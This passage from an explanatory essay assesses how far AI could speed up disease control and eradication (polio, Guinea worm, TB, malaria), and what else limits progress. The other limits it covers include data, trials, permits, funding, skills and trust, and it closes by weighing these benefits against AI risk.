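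Vaccines for diseases of poor countries can also wait years for a late-stage trial. M72/AS01E, a tuberculosis vaccine that the drug company GSK developed without AI, roughly halved cases of active tuberculosis in a phase 2 trial of adults who were already infected. The first results came out in 2018, but phase 3 didn't start until 2024, after the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust agreed to pay about $550 million for it. A better AI model would not have shortened that wait, because researchers already had a promising vaccine and needed someone to fund and organise the trial.

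## Can AI help to control and eradicate diseases?

Eradicating a disease requires that nobody, anywhere, catches it again, so curing the patients who receive treatment is not enough. Doctors have been able to cure most tuberculosis (TB) since the 1950s, yet it still kills more than a million people a year. Guinea worm, a parasite usually caught from dirty drinking water, has no cure or vaccine, but health workers found only 10 human cases in 2025.

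AI has helped find patients and catch clinicians' mistakes, but few studies have measured whether this prevents illness or death. In the last places with polio and Guinea worm, health workers mostly know what to do but struggle to do it.

### What makes a disease eradicable

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, and it was unusually well suited to eradication. The virus infected only humans, so it couldn't return from animals. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a recognisable rash. One dose of a cheap vaccine that survived tropical heat gave years of protection. Political support also lasted, and both the United States and the Soviet Union backed the programme during the Cold War. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and a laboratory accident in England caused two more the following year.

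| Disease | Animal hosts | Are infections easy to see? | Main tools | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | None | Yes | Single-dose vaccine | None since 1978 |
| Polio | None | No, about 1 in 200 causes paralysis | Vaccine in several doses | 52 wild cases reported so far in 2026 |
| Guinea worm | Dogs, cats, baboons | Yes, but only after about a year | Clean water, tethering dogs | 10 people and 684 animals in 2025 |
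| Malaria | Few for the deadliest species, but mosquitoes spread it | Often not | Nets, drugs, partly effective vaccines | 287 million cases in 2025 |
| Tuberculosis | Few, mainly cattle | Often not | Months of drugs, a vaccine that protects adults poorly | 10.6 million people fell ill in 2025 |

Polio is hard to eradicate partly because most infections go unnoticed. Wild polio is still endemic in only two countries, Pakistan and Afghanistan. Pakistan had 10 cases in 2026 by late November, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026), and Afghanistan had 42 by 23 October, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). At one paralysed child per 200 infections, these 52 cases imply roughly 10,000 infections. The two countries also had 52 cases in the whole of 2025, but Pakistan's count has fallen from 31 while Afghanistan's has doubled from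 21. These figures exclude outbreaks caused by the weakened virus in the oral vaccine, which can become dangerous again as it spreads among unvaccinated children.

Guinea worm is easy to recognise because a worm up to a metre long comes out through the patient's skin. There were an estimated 3.5 million cases in 1986, according to *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) by The Carter Center, the American non-profit that leads the eradication campaign. The worm also infects animals, and since 2023 WHO has defined eradication as three years without an adult female worm in any person or animal worldwide.

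Cameroon shows why eradication has to succeed in every country. WHO certified it free of Guinea worm in 2007, but infected dogs later brought the parasite back from Chad. By 2025 Cameroon had 445 of the world's 694 human and animal infections, according to The Carter Center (2026), and in April 2026 WHO declared the disease endemic there again. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026) reports rapid progress, with 88 infected animals in the first four months of 2026, down from 250 in the same months of 2025. It lists only one human case worldwide by the end of May, in Ethiopia. But in November Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026) reported that animal infections were rising again in one province of Chad.

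Malaria and tuberculosis are so far from eradication that the realistic aims are to control them and, in some countries, eliminate them. The number of countries with endemic malaria has fallen from 108 to 80 since 2000, allAfrica reports, but new cases per person at risk are more than four times the level WHO had targeted for 2025. Children under five account for 73% of malaria deaths.

TB deaths have fallen by 35% since 2015, according to Shetty. Hindustan Times' *Global TB Report 2026* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the 10.6 million people who fell ill in 2025 live in India. Far more people, perhaps a quarter of the world's population, carry the bacteria without being ill. Some of them would develop the disease decades from now even if all transmission stopped today.

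Eradicating a disease requires political support that continues after early success. India's malaria cases fell to about 100,000 in 1965 during a worldwide eradication campaign. Then funding weakened, mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide DDT, and by 1976 India had more than 6 million cases.

### Why the last unreached groups decide the outcome

For diseases with a vaccine, a simple formula gives the share of people that health workers need to vaccinate. In a population without immunity, one case infects R0 other people on average. If the share of people vaccinated is c, and the vaccine prevents infection in a share E of them, each case infects only R0 × (1 − c × E) others. The disease dies out if that number stays below 1, so the threshold is:

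coverage = (1 − 1/R0) / E

With an R0 of 5 and a vaccine that is 95% effective, the threshold is 0.8 / 0.95, or 84%.

The formula assumes that unvaccinated people are scattered evenly, but they often live near one another. Suppose 95% of a country's children live in districts with 93% coverage and the other 5% in districts with 40%. The national average is 90%, well above the threshold. But in the low-coverage districts each case still infects about three other people, so the disease keeps spreading there and can reach unvaccinated children elsewhere.

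Raising coverage in the good districts from 93% to 95% would add 1.9 percentage points to the national average but would not stop the outbreak, while raising it in the neglected districts from 40% to 84% would add 2.2 points and stop it. The number of extra vaccinations is similar, but those in the neglected districts are usually much harder to deliver. Pakistan's December campaign aims to reach more than 45 million children, so missing 1% would leave out more than 450,000.

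Vaccination alone often can't reach the threshold for stopping malaria. In 2007, Smith and colleagues estimated that R0 ranged from about 1 to more than 3,000 across 121 African populations. If a vaccine prevented 75% of infections, vaccinating everyone would stop the disease only where R0 was below 4. Elsewhere, countries also need nets, drugs and mosquito control.

A good strategy can sometimes stop a disease without vaccinating most of the population. In eastern Nigeria in the late 1960s, the American doctor William Foege was short of smallpox vaccine, so his team looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one. They stopped transmission before they had vaccinated half the population. This clearly shows that intelligence can greatly improve disease control, but the strategy depended on being able to see who was infected. Using the same approach for TB would require a cheap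 way to find people who don't know they are ill.

### Finding tuberculosis and malaria

In 2024, health services diagnosed about 78% of the people who fell ill with TB, according to ContagionLive's *WHO marks progress against TB in face of funding cuts*. That left more than 2 million people undiagnosed, many of whom could infect others. Chest X-rays can reveal TB before a patient has a cough, but many poor areas have no radiologist to read them. Since 2021, WHO recommendations have allowed software to replace the human reader for people aged 15 and over.

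Qin and colleagues had five AI programs check the X-rays of nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, for TB, and reported in 2021 that all five did better than the radiologists. Using AI to choose who needed a laboratory test would have halved the number of tests while still finding more than 90% of the TB cases.

Suppose a team screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have TB, using software that reads X-rays. If the software detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 70% of healthy people, it flags 90 people with TB, misses the other 10, and wrongly flags 2,970 healthy people. The laboratory tests 3,060 people instead of 10,000. At about $8 a test, this saves roughly $55,500, so X-raying everyone first is cheaper only if each X-ray costs less than about $5.55.

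MacPherson and colleagues (2021) tested whether screening that included AI-read X-rays led people to start TB treatment sooner. They randomly assigned adults with a cough at a clinic in Blantyre, Malawi, to different kinds of care. Among those who turned out to need TB treatment, people offered an HIV test and an AI-read X-ray typically started it after one day, compared with 11 days under usual care. Too few participants had TB for the trial to show whether this saved lives.

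The best evidence that finding TB cases prevents illness comes from a trial that didn't use AI. In Vietnam, Marks and colleagues offered every adult in randomly chosen communities a sputum test once a year for three years. In the fourth year, TB was 44% less common there than in the comparison communities. AI-read X-rays might achieve something similar at lower cost, but it would take a trial of the same kind to find out. The benefit would depend on patients completing months of treatment.

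AI tools for diagnosing malaria have to compete with a rapid test that costs less than a dollar and gives a result in about 15 minutes without electricity or a microscope. Das and colleagues (2022) tested an AI microscope that detected about 91% of infections but wrongly flagged about 24% of uninfected people. That error rate would be a serious problem in a country close to eliminating malaria, where nearly everyone tested is uninfected. AI microscopes could still be useful where parasites have lost the gene that common rapid tests rely on, although newer rapid tests can also detect many of those infections.

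### Mapping settlements and forecasting outbreaks

Vaccination teams used to plan their routes from hand-drawn maps, which often left out small or new settlements. AI can find buildings in satellite images, and Google has published a map of 1.8 billion buildings across Africa and large parts of Asia and Latin America. During Nigeria's polio campaign, software and human analysts mapped settlements across the north, and many vaccinators carried phones that recorded their routes. Supervisors could then see which settlements the teams had missed.

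Nigeria's last case of wild polio was in 2016. The maps probably helped, but Nigeria also reorganised its programme and supervised workers more closely, so nobody can say how much sooner transmission ended because of the maps. In parts of Borno state held by the armed group Boko Haram, satellite images showed where people were still living, but health workers couldn't reach them safely. Soldiers and local militia members vaccinated many of the children instead.

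Forecasts have a mixed record. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches, predicted about twice as many flu-related doctor visits in early 2013 as American health authorities recorded. Today's systems draw on better data. *Reviewing a Harrowing Year for Outbreaks* (Davis, 2026) describes BEACON, a Boston University system in which people and AI tools track reports of disease around the world. Its recent alerts include bird flu on an American mink farm, which is worrying because minks can help flu viruses adapt to other mammals. An early alert can save lives only if someone acts on it, and counting alerts doesn't measure how often that happens.

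Statistical maps have also helped in the search for Guinea worm. According to The Carter Center, one map marked the Fianga area of Chad as suitable for the parasite before anyone detected it there in March 2023. That is encouraging, but judging the map requires knowing how many other areas it marked and how many of those had the worm.

### Supporting clinicians

In poor countries, a nurse or clinical officer may see dozens of patients a day without a specialist to consult. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied whether an AI assistant could help. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, checked the clinician's notes during each visit. It showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it found, but the clinician still made every decision.

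The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14, a large effect for a cheap tool. The clinicians needed training and encouragement from colleagues before they used it well.

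The effect on patients' health was less clear. When researchers followed up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most patients at such clinics recover whatever the clinician does, so even a good tool may have little visible effect on the average patient. OpenAI, which sells the model, helped to run the study. PATH, a health non-profit, has since worked with Penda on a trial designed to measure treatment failure directly.

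The evidence on outcomes is stronger for older software. In Tanzania, Tan and colleagues tested a tablet program that guided clinicians through fixed rules for treating sick children, along with extra diagnostic tests and training. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 23% of consultations, compared with 70% at ordinary clinics, and the children recovered equally well. Prescribing fewer antibiotics should slow the spread of resistance. The result also sets a standard for chatbots, which should have to be shown to help more than a simple checklist does.

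### Would more intelligence remove the obstacles?

**Insecurity.** Eight of Pakistan's 10 polio cases in 2026 were in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province on the Afghan border where gunmen have killed vaccinators and the police who guard them. In Afghanistan, the Taliban suspended polio campaigns in 2024 and later allowed them mainly at mosques and other fixed sites, instead of door to door. Afghan officials attribute the rise in cases there to the return of refugees from Pakistan. AI could help predict where these families will settle, so that vaccinators can meet them. But it can't make travel safe for vaccinators, and those in Afghanistan would still need the Taliban's permission to visit homes.

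Guinea worm campaigns face the same obstacle. Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues report in *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)* that health workers have limited access to parts of Mali, South Sudan and Sudan. Sudan hasn't found a case since 2002, but WHO can't certify it as free of the disease because of the fighting. Yet Mali eliminated trachoma, an eye disease, as a public health problem by 2023, even in some insecure areas. The Carter Center credits strong national leadership and help from non-profits. So campaigns can sometimes succeed despite insecurity, but the skills they need are mostly political.

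**Refusal.** In 2011 the CIA ran a fake vaccination drive in Pakistan while looking for Osama bin Laden. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann later found that vaccination rates fell by 23–39% in districts with strong support for Islamist parties, relative to other districts. Parents who refused had a real reason for distrust, so better information about vaccines would have addressed only part of their concern. Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026) describes officials asking religious leaders to help promote vaccination. This may work better because parents already trust those leaders.

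In 2024, Costello and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced Americans' belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the participants had volunteered to talk to a chatbot, and the researchers measured beliefs rather than vaccinations. A parent in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa might well distrust an American company's chatbot as much as an American vaccine campaign.

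Research has already helped with animal infections by showing that dogs can catch Guinea worm from raw fish scraps. Genetic analysis has also shown that every country with the disease is failing to detect some infections. AI might help design a drug for dogs or a quicker test. But an infection takes 10 to 14 months to show, so each new method needs at least a year of testing.

Much of the remaining work is laborious. Villagers have to tether their dogs and bury fish waste, and in the first half of 2025 only 45% of eligible dogs in Chad's affected villages were tethered. After Ethiopia's single human case in 2026, investigators visited 3,286 households and checked more than 1,100 dogs and cats without finding another infection. AI could narrow such searches, but people would still have to carry them out. WHO's *Dracunculiasis eradication* concludes that the campaign has taken longer than anyone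 originally expected.

AI would help most directly with **drug and insecticide resistance**, by speeding up the development of new drugs and insecticides to replace the ones that fail. Resistance to at least one insecticide is now confirmed in 49 countries. Nine African countries have also detected *Anopheles stephensi*, an invasive mosquito that can spread malaria in cities. Because resistance keeps evolving, a new drug may eventually fail too, but getting it three years earlier could still prevent many deaths.

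Some solutions already exist but cost more than standard ones. In a Tanzanian trial, Mosha and colleagues found that bed nets treated with a second insecticide, chlorfenapyr, cut children's malaria cases by 44% over two years compared with standard nets. A health ministry that can't afford enough of these nets needs more money rather than new ideas.

**Aid cuts.** The United States closed its main aid agency in 2025 and left WHO in January 2026. Medical Brief reports that the withdrawal forced WHO to cut its proposed spending by 21%. The international polio programme planned for a 40% smaller budget in 2026. In the worst case, cuts to TB funding could cause 2.2 million extra deaths by 2030, according to a modelling study cited in Harvard GHELI's *Calling for Country-Led TB Responses* (2026). WHO's upper estimate is 2 million extra deaths over the decade to 2035.

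So far, the measured harm from the TB cuts is smaller than these projections might suggest. WHO found no clear damage to TB services in the 2025 data. Reported TB funding worldwide rose from $5.9 billion in 2024 to $6.6 billion in 2025, though it fell in some badly affected countries. Some effects may take years to appear, because an untreated patient can infect people who don't fall ill until much later.

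AI can make limited money go further, for example by reducing the number of laboratory tests or showing which districts most need mosquito nets. If better targeting had made malaria funding 20% more effective in 2025, the share of needs met would have risen substantially, from 38% to about 46%, but more than half of the need would still have been unmet.

### Amodei's hopes and doubts

Amodei is more hopeful about spreading health care through poor countries than about most other kinds of development. He argues that past eradication campaigns succeeded partly through good decisions, that mathematical models already help guide such campaigns, and that AI could improve both the models and the delivery of supplies. As an early donor to the charity evaluator GiveWell, he learned that some health charities achieve far more than others with the same money, and he hopes AI-assisted programmes will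 achieve even more. His goal is that, 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, poor countries will be healthier than rich countries are today.

Foege's smallpox strategy supports the argument about good decisions. Polio and Guinea worm are further from eradication than Amodei's figure of fewer than 100 cases a year for each suggests. The figure leaves out infected animals and vaccine-derived polio, and the last cases are in places where decisions are hardest to carry out.

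He acknowledges that corruption and weak institutions could block good plans, and that people may refuse treatments that work. He also worries that those least able to make good decisions might reject the technology that would help them decide, and so fall further behind. He thinks it would be wrong to force them, but hopes that better scientific understanding, perhaps with AI's help, will persuade them. He expects the problem to fade because most people eventually adopt useful technologies.

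That may be true of a cancer drug, which can help the patients who accept it even if others refuse. It is less reassuring for eradication, because a small minority of parents who refuse a vaccine can keep a disease spreading if they live in the same few districts.

Amodei's most interesting suggestion is to control diseases in ways that don't depend on millions of individual decisions. Health workers could release mosquitoes carrying a bacterium that stops them from spreading a disease. In a randomised trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, this approach cut dengue cases by 77% without using AI. Scientists could also use a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population, to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

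Using a gene drive would depend on one political decision instead of many personal ones, and a government can refuse. In August 2025, Burkina Faso stopped the work of Target Malaria, a research project developing gene drives, days after the project released genetically modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. Amodei notes that the technologies people have actually held back, such as nuclear power, tend to be those that require collective decisions. AI might help scientists build a safer gene drive, but they would still need permission to release it.

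## What would remove the bottlenecks?

Governments, funders and researchers can shorten many of the delays that smarter AI would leave in place. The table sorts the causes of delay into six kinds. Most projects face several, so removing one may achieve little while others remain.

| Limit | Remedy | Who can apply it | Best evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Public datasets | Funders, journals | AlphaFold learned from a public archive | Errors spread to every model trained on the data |
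| Physical time | Robots, parallel tests, earlier signs of success | Laboratories, regulators | A robot ran 688 experiments in eight days | An early sign can mislead |
| Rules | Overlapping steps, shared trials, deadlines | Regulators, legislators | COVID-19 vaccines arrived within a year | Missed harms |
| Money | A promise to buy the product | Governments, foundations | Pneumococcal vaccine spread faster than a similar vaccine | Overpaying |
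| Skills | Training, borrowed specialists | Employers, governments | Coaching helped Nairobi clinicians use an AI assistant | Other work loses scarce staff |
| Trust | A real say for the people affected | Health services, local authorities | A randomised trial in Sierra Leone | Slower decisions |

### Public data

AlphaFold depended on half a century of shared measurements of protein structures. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, opened in 1971 with seven structures, according to *Protein Data Bank*. The archive now holds more than 230,000, as Liang and Zardecki note in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)* (2025). Journals and funders came to require researchers to share their structures before publication (*FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments*).

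AlphaFold learned from these structures and from public databases of protein sequences. If two positions in a protein tend to mutate together across species, they probably touch, which is a clue to how the protein folds. AlphaFold is therefore weaker on proteins with few known relatives and on highly variable ones such as antibodies, as *A practical guide to FAIR data management* explains.

Measuring the archive's structures again would cost about $19 billion, according to *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*. Yet most biological databases rely on short-term grants. In *The missing link in FAIR data policy*, Poveda, Farrell and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that less than 1% of life-science research funding would sustain the most important ones worldwide. Several of them work at an institute that runs such databases, so they have a stake in the estimate. But even twice that amount would be small compared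 with the cost of losing the data.

Researchers are building new datasets to try to repeat AlphaFold's success. OpenBind, a British project, plans to measure 500,000 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules attached, about 20 times as many as researchers had collected in 50 years. This could improve models' performance on novel drugs, where they are currently weak. A project led by the University of California San Diego will expand the database of RNA structures fivefold, partly to help engineer hardier crops, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

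In materials science, Meta released more than 100 million calculations in 2024, but like earlier databases, these don't account for disordered crystals. Records of failed experiments might help more. In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on a laboratory's old notebooks, including recipes that hadn't worked. Its suggestions for new reactions succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for experienced chemists. Chemists rarely publish their failed experiments, but funders could require them to.

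Protein structures were unusually well suited to a shared archive because a structure measured in one laboratory is useful to all the others. A maize yield depends on the field's soil and that year's rain, so a model would need far more measurements from farms to learn as much.

### Shorter waits in the laboratory and the clinic

Robots save time mainly by working without breaks. In 2020, Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a catalyst mixture six times as active as the one it started with. The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, about a quarter of that rate, partly because it must heat its samples in furnaces. These rates don't measure how much sooner a product will arrive, and a robot that misreads its samples will also produce errors more quickly.

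Running experiments in parallel saves time but gives researchers fewer chances to use one result to choose the next test. Suppose a chemist has 100 tests to run, and each takes a week in a furnace. Running them one after another takes nearly two years, but she can learn from every result. With 100 furnaces she needs only a week, but she can't adjust the plan along the way. Ten rounds of ten tests take ten weeks and let her adjust it nine times. Good AI makes this compromise more attractive because it can choose better tests for each round.

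Trials in people can be shorter if doctors measure something that changes before the outcome they care about. Osteoporosis trials, for example, are slow because fractures are rare. In December 2025 the FDA accepted hip bone density as a substitute for fractures in some of these trials, after researchers pooled results from dozens of earlier ones. That should speed up new osteoporosis drugs more than faster laboratory work would.

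Such substitutes can also be misleading. In a trial published in 1990, sodium fluoride raised the bone density of women's spines by 35%, but the women didn't have significantly fewer spinal fractures, and they had more fractures elsewhere. If regulators had relied on spine density alone, they might have approved a harmful drug.

### How COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year

Moderna and US government scientists settled on the design of their COVID-19 vaccine two days after China shared the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The first volunteer received it 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, and the FDA authorised it in December. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only two of the eleven months' worth of days between sequence and authorisation. The design was quick partly because scientists had already studied related coronaviruses,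 according to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*.

Most of the time saved came from doing in parallel the steps that companies usually do one after another. The table uses *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a US Government Accountability Office report on the federal programme that supported six vaccines.

| Step | Usual practice | COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before trials in people | At least half the companies finished some of them later |
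| Review between phases 2 and 3 | About six months at one company | Three weeks at the same company |
| Large-scale manufacturing | After successful trials | During trials |
| Small safety trials before phase 3 | Required | Kept |
| Safety follow-up before approval | At least six months | About two months, for emergency use |

Overlapping steps is expensive because a company may produce a large stock of a vaccine that then fails. The government took on much of this risk, committing about $13 billion by the end of 2020. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* puts the total for development and advance purchases at more than $18 billion.

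One company told GAO it might use more vaccine per person than necessary because it hadn't taken the time to find the lowest effective dose. The shorter follow-up was a bigger worry, although the FDA says most side effects appear within six weeks. Waiting longer would not have revealed the rarest ones, which trials are too small to detect. For example, early monitoring found about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. About 22,000 people received two doses in its trial, so at that rate researchers would have expected about 0.5 cases.

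Factories then became the bottleneck. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they were due to deliver by the end of March. GAO found that one factory was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week.

Other diseases won't get this much money, but some of the methods are cheap. Phase 3 of the tuberculosis vaccine M72/AS01E started six years after the first phase 2 results. A funder willing to risk a few million dollars could have prepared the phase 3 sites before the phase 2 results came in. No permanent organisation took on that role after the pandemic. *Maintaining Warp Speed* praises the US programme's central leadership but criticises it for being temporary and limited to COVID-19.

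### Shared trials, deliberate infection and faster reviews

A platform trial compares several treatments with one shared group of patients who get none of them. If four drugs each need 500 patients and a comparison group of 500, separate trials need 4,000 people and a platform trial needs 2,500. Hospitals also set up one trial instead of four. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested COVID-19 treatments this way and within 100 days showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. It was quick because hospitals across one national health service enrolled patients during ordinary care, with little paperwork. Countries without such a network would have to build one before the next emergency.

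In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or placebo and then deliberately infect them, so nobody has to wait for natural infections. The FDA approved a cholera vaccine for travellers in 2016 based largely on such a trial, in which the vaccine prevented 90% of moderate and severe cases among volunteers infected ten days after vaccination. Researchers can run these trials for cholera and malaria because doctors can cure both quickly, but they are much harder to justify for tuberculosis, which takes months to treat.

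Challenge trials involve small groups of healthy adults, so researchers still need other studies to find rare side effects and collect data on children. Results can also differ from those in the field. A typhoid vaccine was 55% effective in an Oxford challenge trial but 82% effective among children in Nepal. Britain's COVID-19 challenge study began in March 2021, too late to speed up the first vaccines, so it would help to agree on the ethics and prepare facilities in advance.

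In 2025 the FDA introduced vouchers for selected companies, promising them a review in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. For a drug that takes 12 years to develop, that would save about 7% of the development time. In early 2026 the agency's leaders said they would normally require one main trial instead of two. This will save money, but less time than it seems, because companies often run the two trials at the same time. A second trial also guards against a lucky result in the first.

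### Permits, and AI that reads them

Full environmental reviews of US federal projects took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Congress set a two-year limit in 2023, but a deadline doesn't give agencies more staff, and courts may reject a hurried review. Germany went further in 2022, when it declared renewable energy to be of "overriding public interest", which gives it more weight against competing concerns, and told its states to set aside 2% of the country's land for wind farms. In 2024 German authorities approved about 14 GW of onshore wind, 85% more than the year before. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, but it is much better evidence that legal changes can speed up approvals than a promised deadline is.

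AI can speed up the paperwork. In 2025 the British government reported that its Extract tool converted old planning records into usable data in three minutes each, compared with one to two hours by hand. But researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found in 2024 that language models answered yes-or-no questions about environmental reviews better than open-ended ones, which are closer to what an official has to decide. Newer models are probably better at both.

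AI tools' mistakes can use up the time they save. Soon after the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in 2025, employees told CNN that it had cited studies that didn't exist. If reviewers have to check every reference, the tool saves them less time. Opponents of a project can use AI too, which could leave the queue for approval as long as before. A British service called Objector drafts objections to planning applications for £45, and officials have to consider each one.

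### Promising to buy what does not exist yet

In an advance market commitment, donors promise to top up the price of a future product if it meets a set standard and the manufacturer caps what it charges poor countries. Donors pay nothing if no such product appears, so they don't have to guess which laboratory will succeed. The hypothetical antibiotic described earlier would lose its maker $250 million. A commitment would have to cover that loss, or $200 million if AI made discovery free, and also compensate the maker for the risk of failure.

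The main test of an advance market commitment so far was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes how five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. Manufacturers agreed to ten-year contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose, and each could earn a share of the fund equal to its promised share of the 200 million doses needed each year. A company that promised 30 million doses a year could earn 15%, or $225 million, on top of the price. With a simple bonus per dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, but more slowly.

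By 2016 the pneumococcal vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, and Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that it has saved 700,000 lives. Nobody knows how many of those the commitment saved, because donors might have bought the vaccine anyway. Kremer and colleagues therefore compare the vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which donors bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in the poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. This is only one comparison between two different vaccines, and Kremer and colleagues helped design the commitment.

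The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) is far more critical. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, so the commitment did little to speed up research. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the money. Shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. MSF reported that an Indian manufacturer, the Serum Institute, later offered its own vaccine at $6 per child, compared with $10.50 at the scheme's original price.

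Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted a lower price. But they calculate that offering $2 would have been worse than offering $3.50 if it carried even a 4% risk of the companies refusing, because the vaccine was worth so much more than it cost. This is a good defence of the price, though it depends on what else donors would have done with the savings. They largely agree with MSF about research, since vaccines for the strains common in poor countries were already in late trials. The pilot is therefore decent evidence that a commitment gets factories built sooner, but hardly any evidence that it produces inventions.

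Frontier, a fund started by technology companies in 2022, is a better test of that. It promised $925 million to remove CO2 from the air, mostly with methods that had barely been used at scale, and much of the removal it has ordered is due in later years. England's health service has tried a variation, paying a fixed yearly fee for two antibiotics however few patients need them. This removes the conflict between earning money from a new antibiotic and saving it for emergencies.

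### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). The mission addresses missing data and scarce computing more than permits, trials or delivery.

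So far the Genesis Mission has mostly produced tools and grants. In July 2026, after several delays, the Energy Department showed a recorded demonstration of a platform that gives researchers access to AI models, supercomputers and laboratory data, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). By October the department had selected 297 projects. One will simulate a fusion machine that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building, another will map geothermal reservoirs, and a $60 million project aims to get nuclear plants built faster. Some of the awards appear to come from AI programmes that the department had already planned, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

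About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have committed $2.5 billion in forms such as computing and access to models (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). But both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, told Wilkinson that preparing existing datasets for AI still needs "a huge amount of effort".

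Gil also disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). AI models need new measurements, so paying for computing by cutting experiments would undermine the programme. Success will also be hard to measure, because AI makes papers and patents easier to write. Counting them could show productivity doubling even if useful discoveries came no faster.

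Other governments have started smaller programmes. Britain announced up to £137 million for AI in science in November 2025, and the European Union launched a €107 million pilot called RAISE the same month. Like Genesis, both pay mainly for research, so any effect on energy or medicine will take years to show.

### Finding skilled people

Even with enough money, projects can't hire experienced staff immediately. Operation Warp Speed helped foreign engineers get visas faster and asked the military to lend 16 quality-control staff to two vaccine factories. These measures are quick, but they take people from other work. Training has longer-lasting benefits, and governments could do more of it in energy, where companies name a lack of digital skills as the main barrier to using AI. The IEA finds that less than half of the world's energy demand is in places with policies to promote AI in the energy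 sector.

### The case against haste

Many checks exist because people were harmed without them. In 2016 the Philippines began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new dengue vaccine, although a trial had found more hospital admissions among the youngest vaccinated children. More than 800,000 children had received it by late 2017, when its manufacturer, Sanofi, announced that it could make dengue worse in people who had never had the disease. Larson and colleagues found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018. A hurried decision about one vaccine can therefore reduce protection against other diseases.

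Delay also kills people, so some checks have to be cut. Cutting a six-month data review to three weeks loses little if the same experts read the same data. Cutting follow-up always loses some evidence, but it is easier to justify when thousands of people are dying each day than when a drug would compete with several good ones.

Trust can also make a programme faster. In Sierra Leone, Christensen and colleagues randomly assigned some clinics to hold meetings where residents and staff discussed and monitored care, and others to give good staff public awards. When Ebola arrived in 2014, areas around these clinics reported 62% more cases than other areas, apparently because more sick people came forward. Fewer patients died there. The meetings had begun before the epidemic, and building the same trust during one would have been hard.

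Local consent matters for clean energy as well. In 2021 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the permits for two wind farms on the Fosen peninsula were invalid because they violated the rights of Sámi reindeer herders. The turbines were already running, and it took until 2024 to settle with all the herders. Reaching an agreement before construction might have delayed the wind farms, but it would have spared both sides years of legal uncertainty.

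## Are these benefits as important as preventing harm from AI?

Ending malaria a year earlier would save hundreds of thousands of people, but an AI catastrophe could kill billions. To compare the two, people have to guess how likely a catastrophe is and how much delaying AI development would reduce the risk. Much of the work on energy, climate, food and disease doesn't make AI any more dangerous, so people often don't have to choose between these benefits and preventing harm.

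### The case for equal importance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year. UN agencies estimated that 4.8 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2023, mostly from causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat. These deaths are certain, whereas an AI catastrophe might never happen. A government that slows AI down for safety may therefore be letting people die, even though nobody can say which ones.

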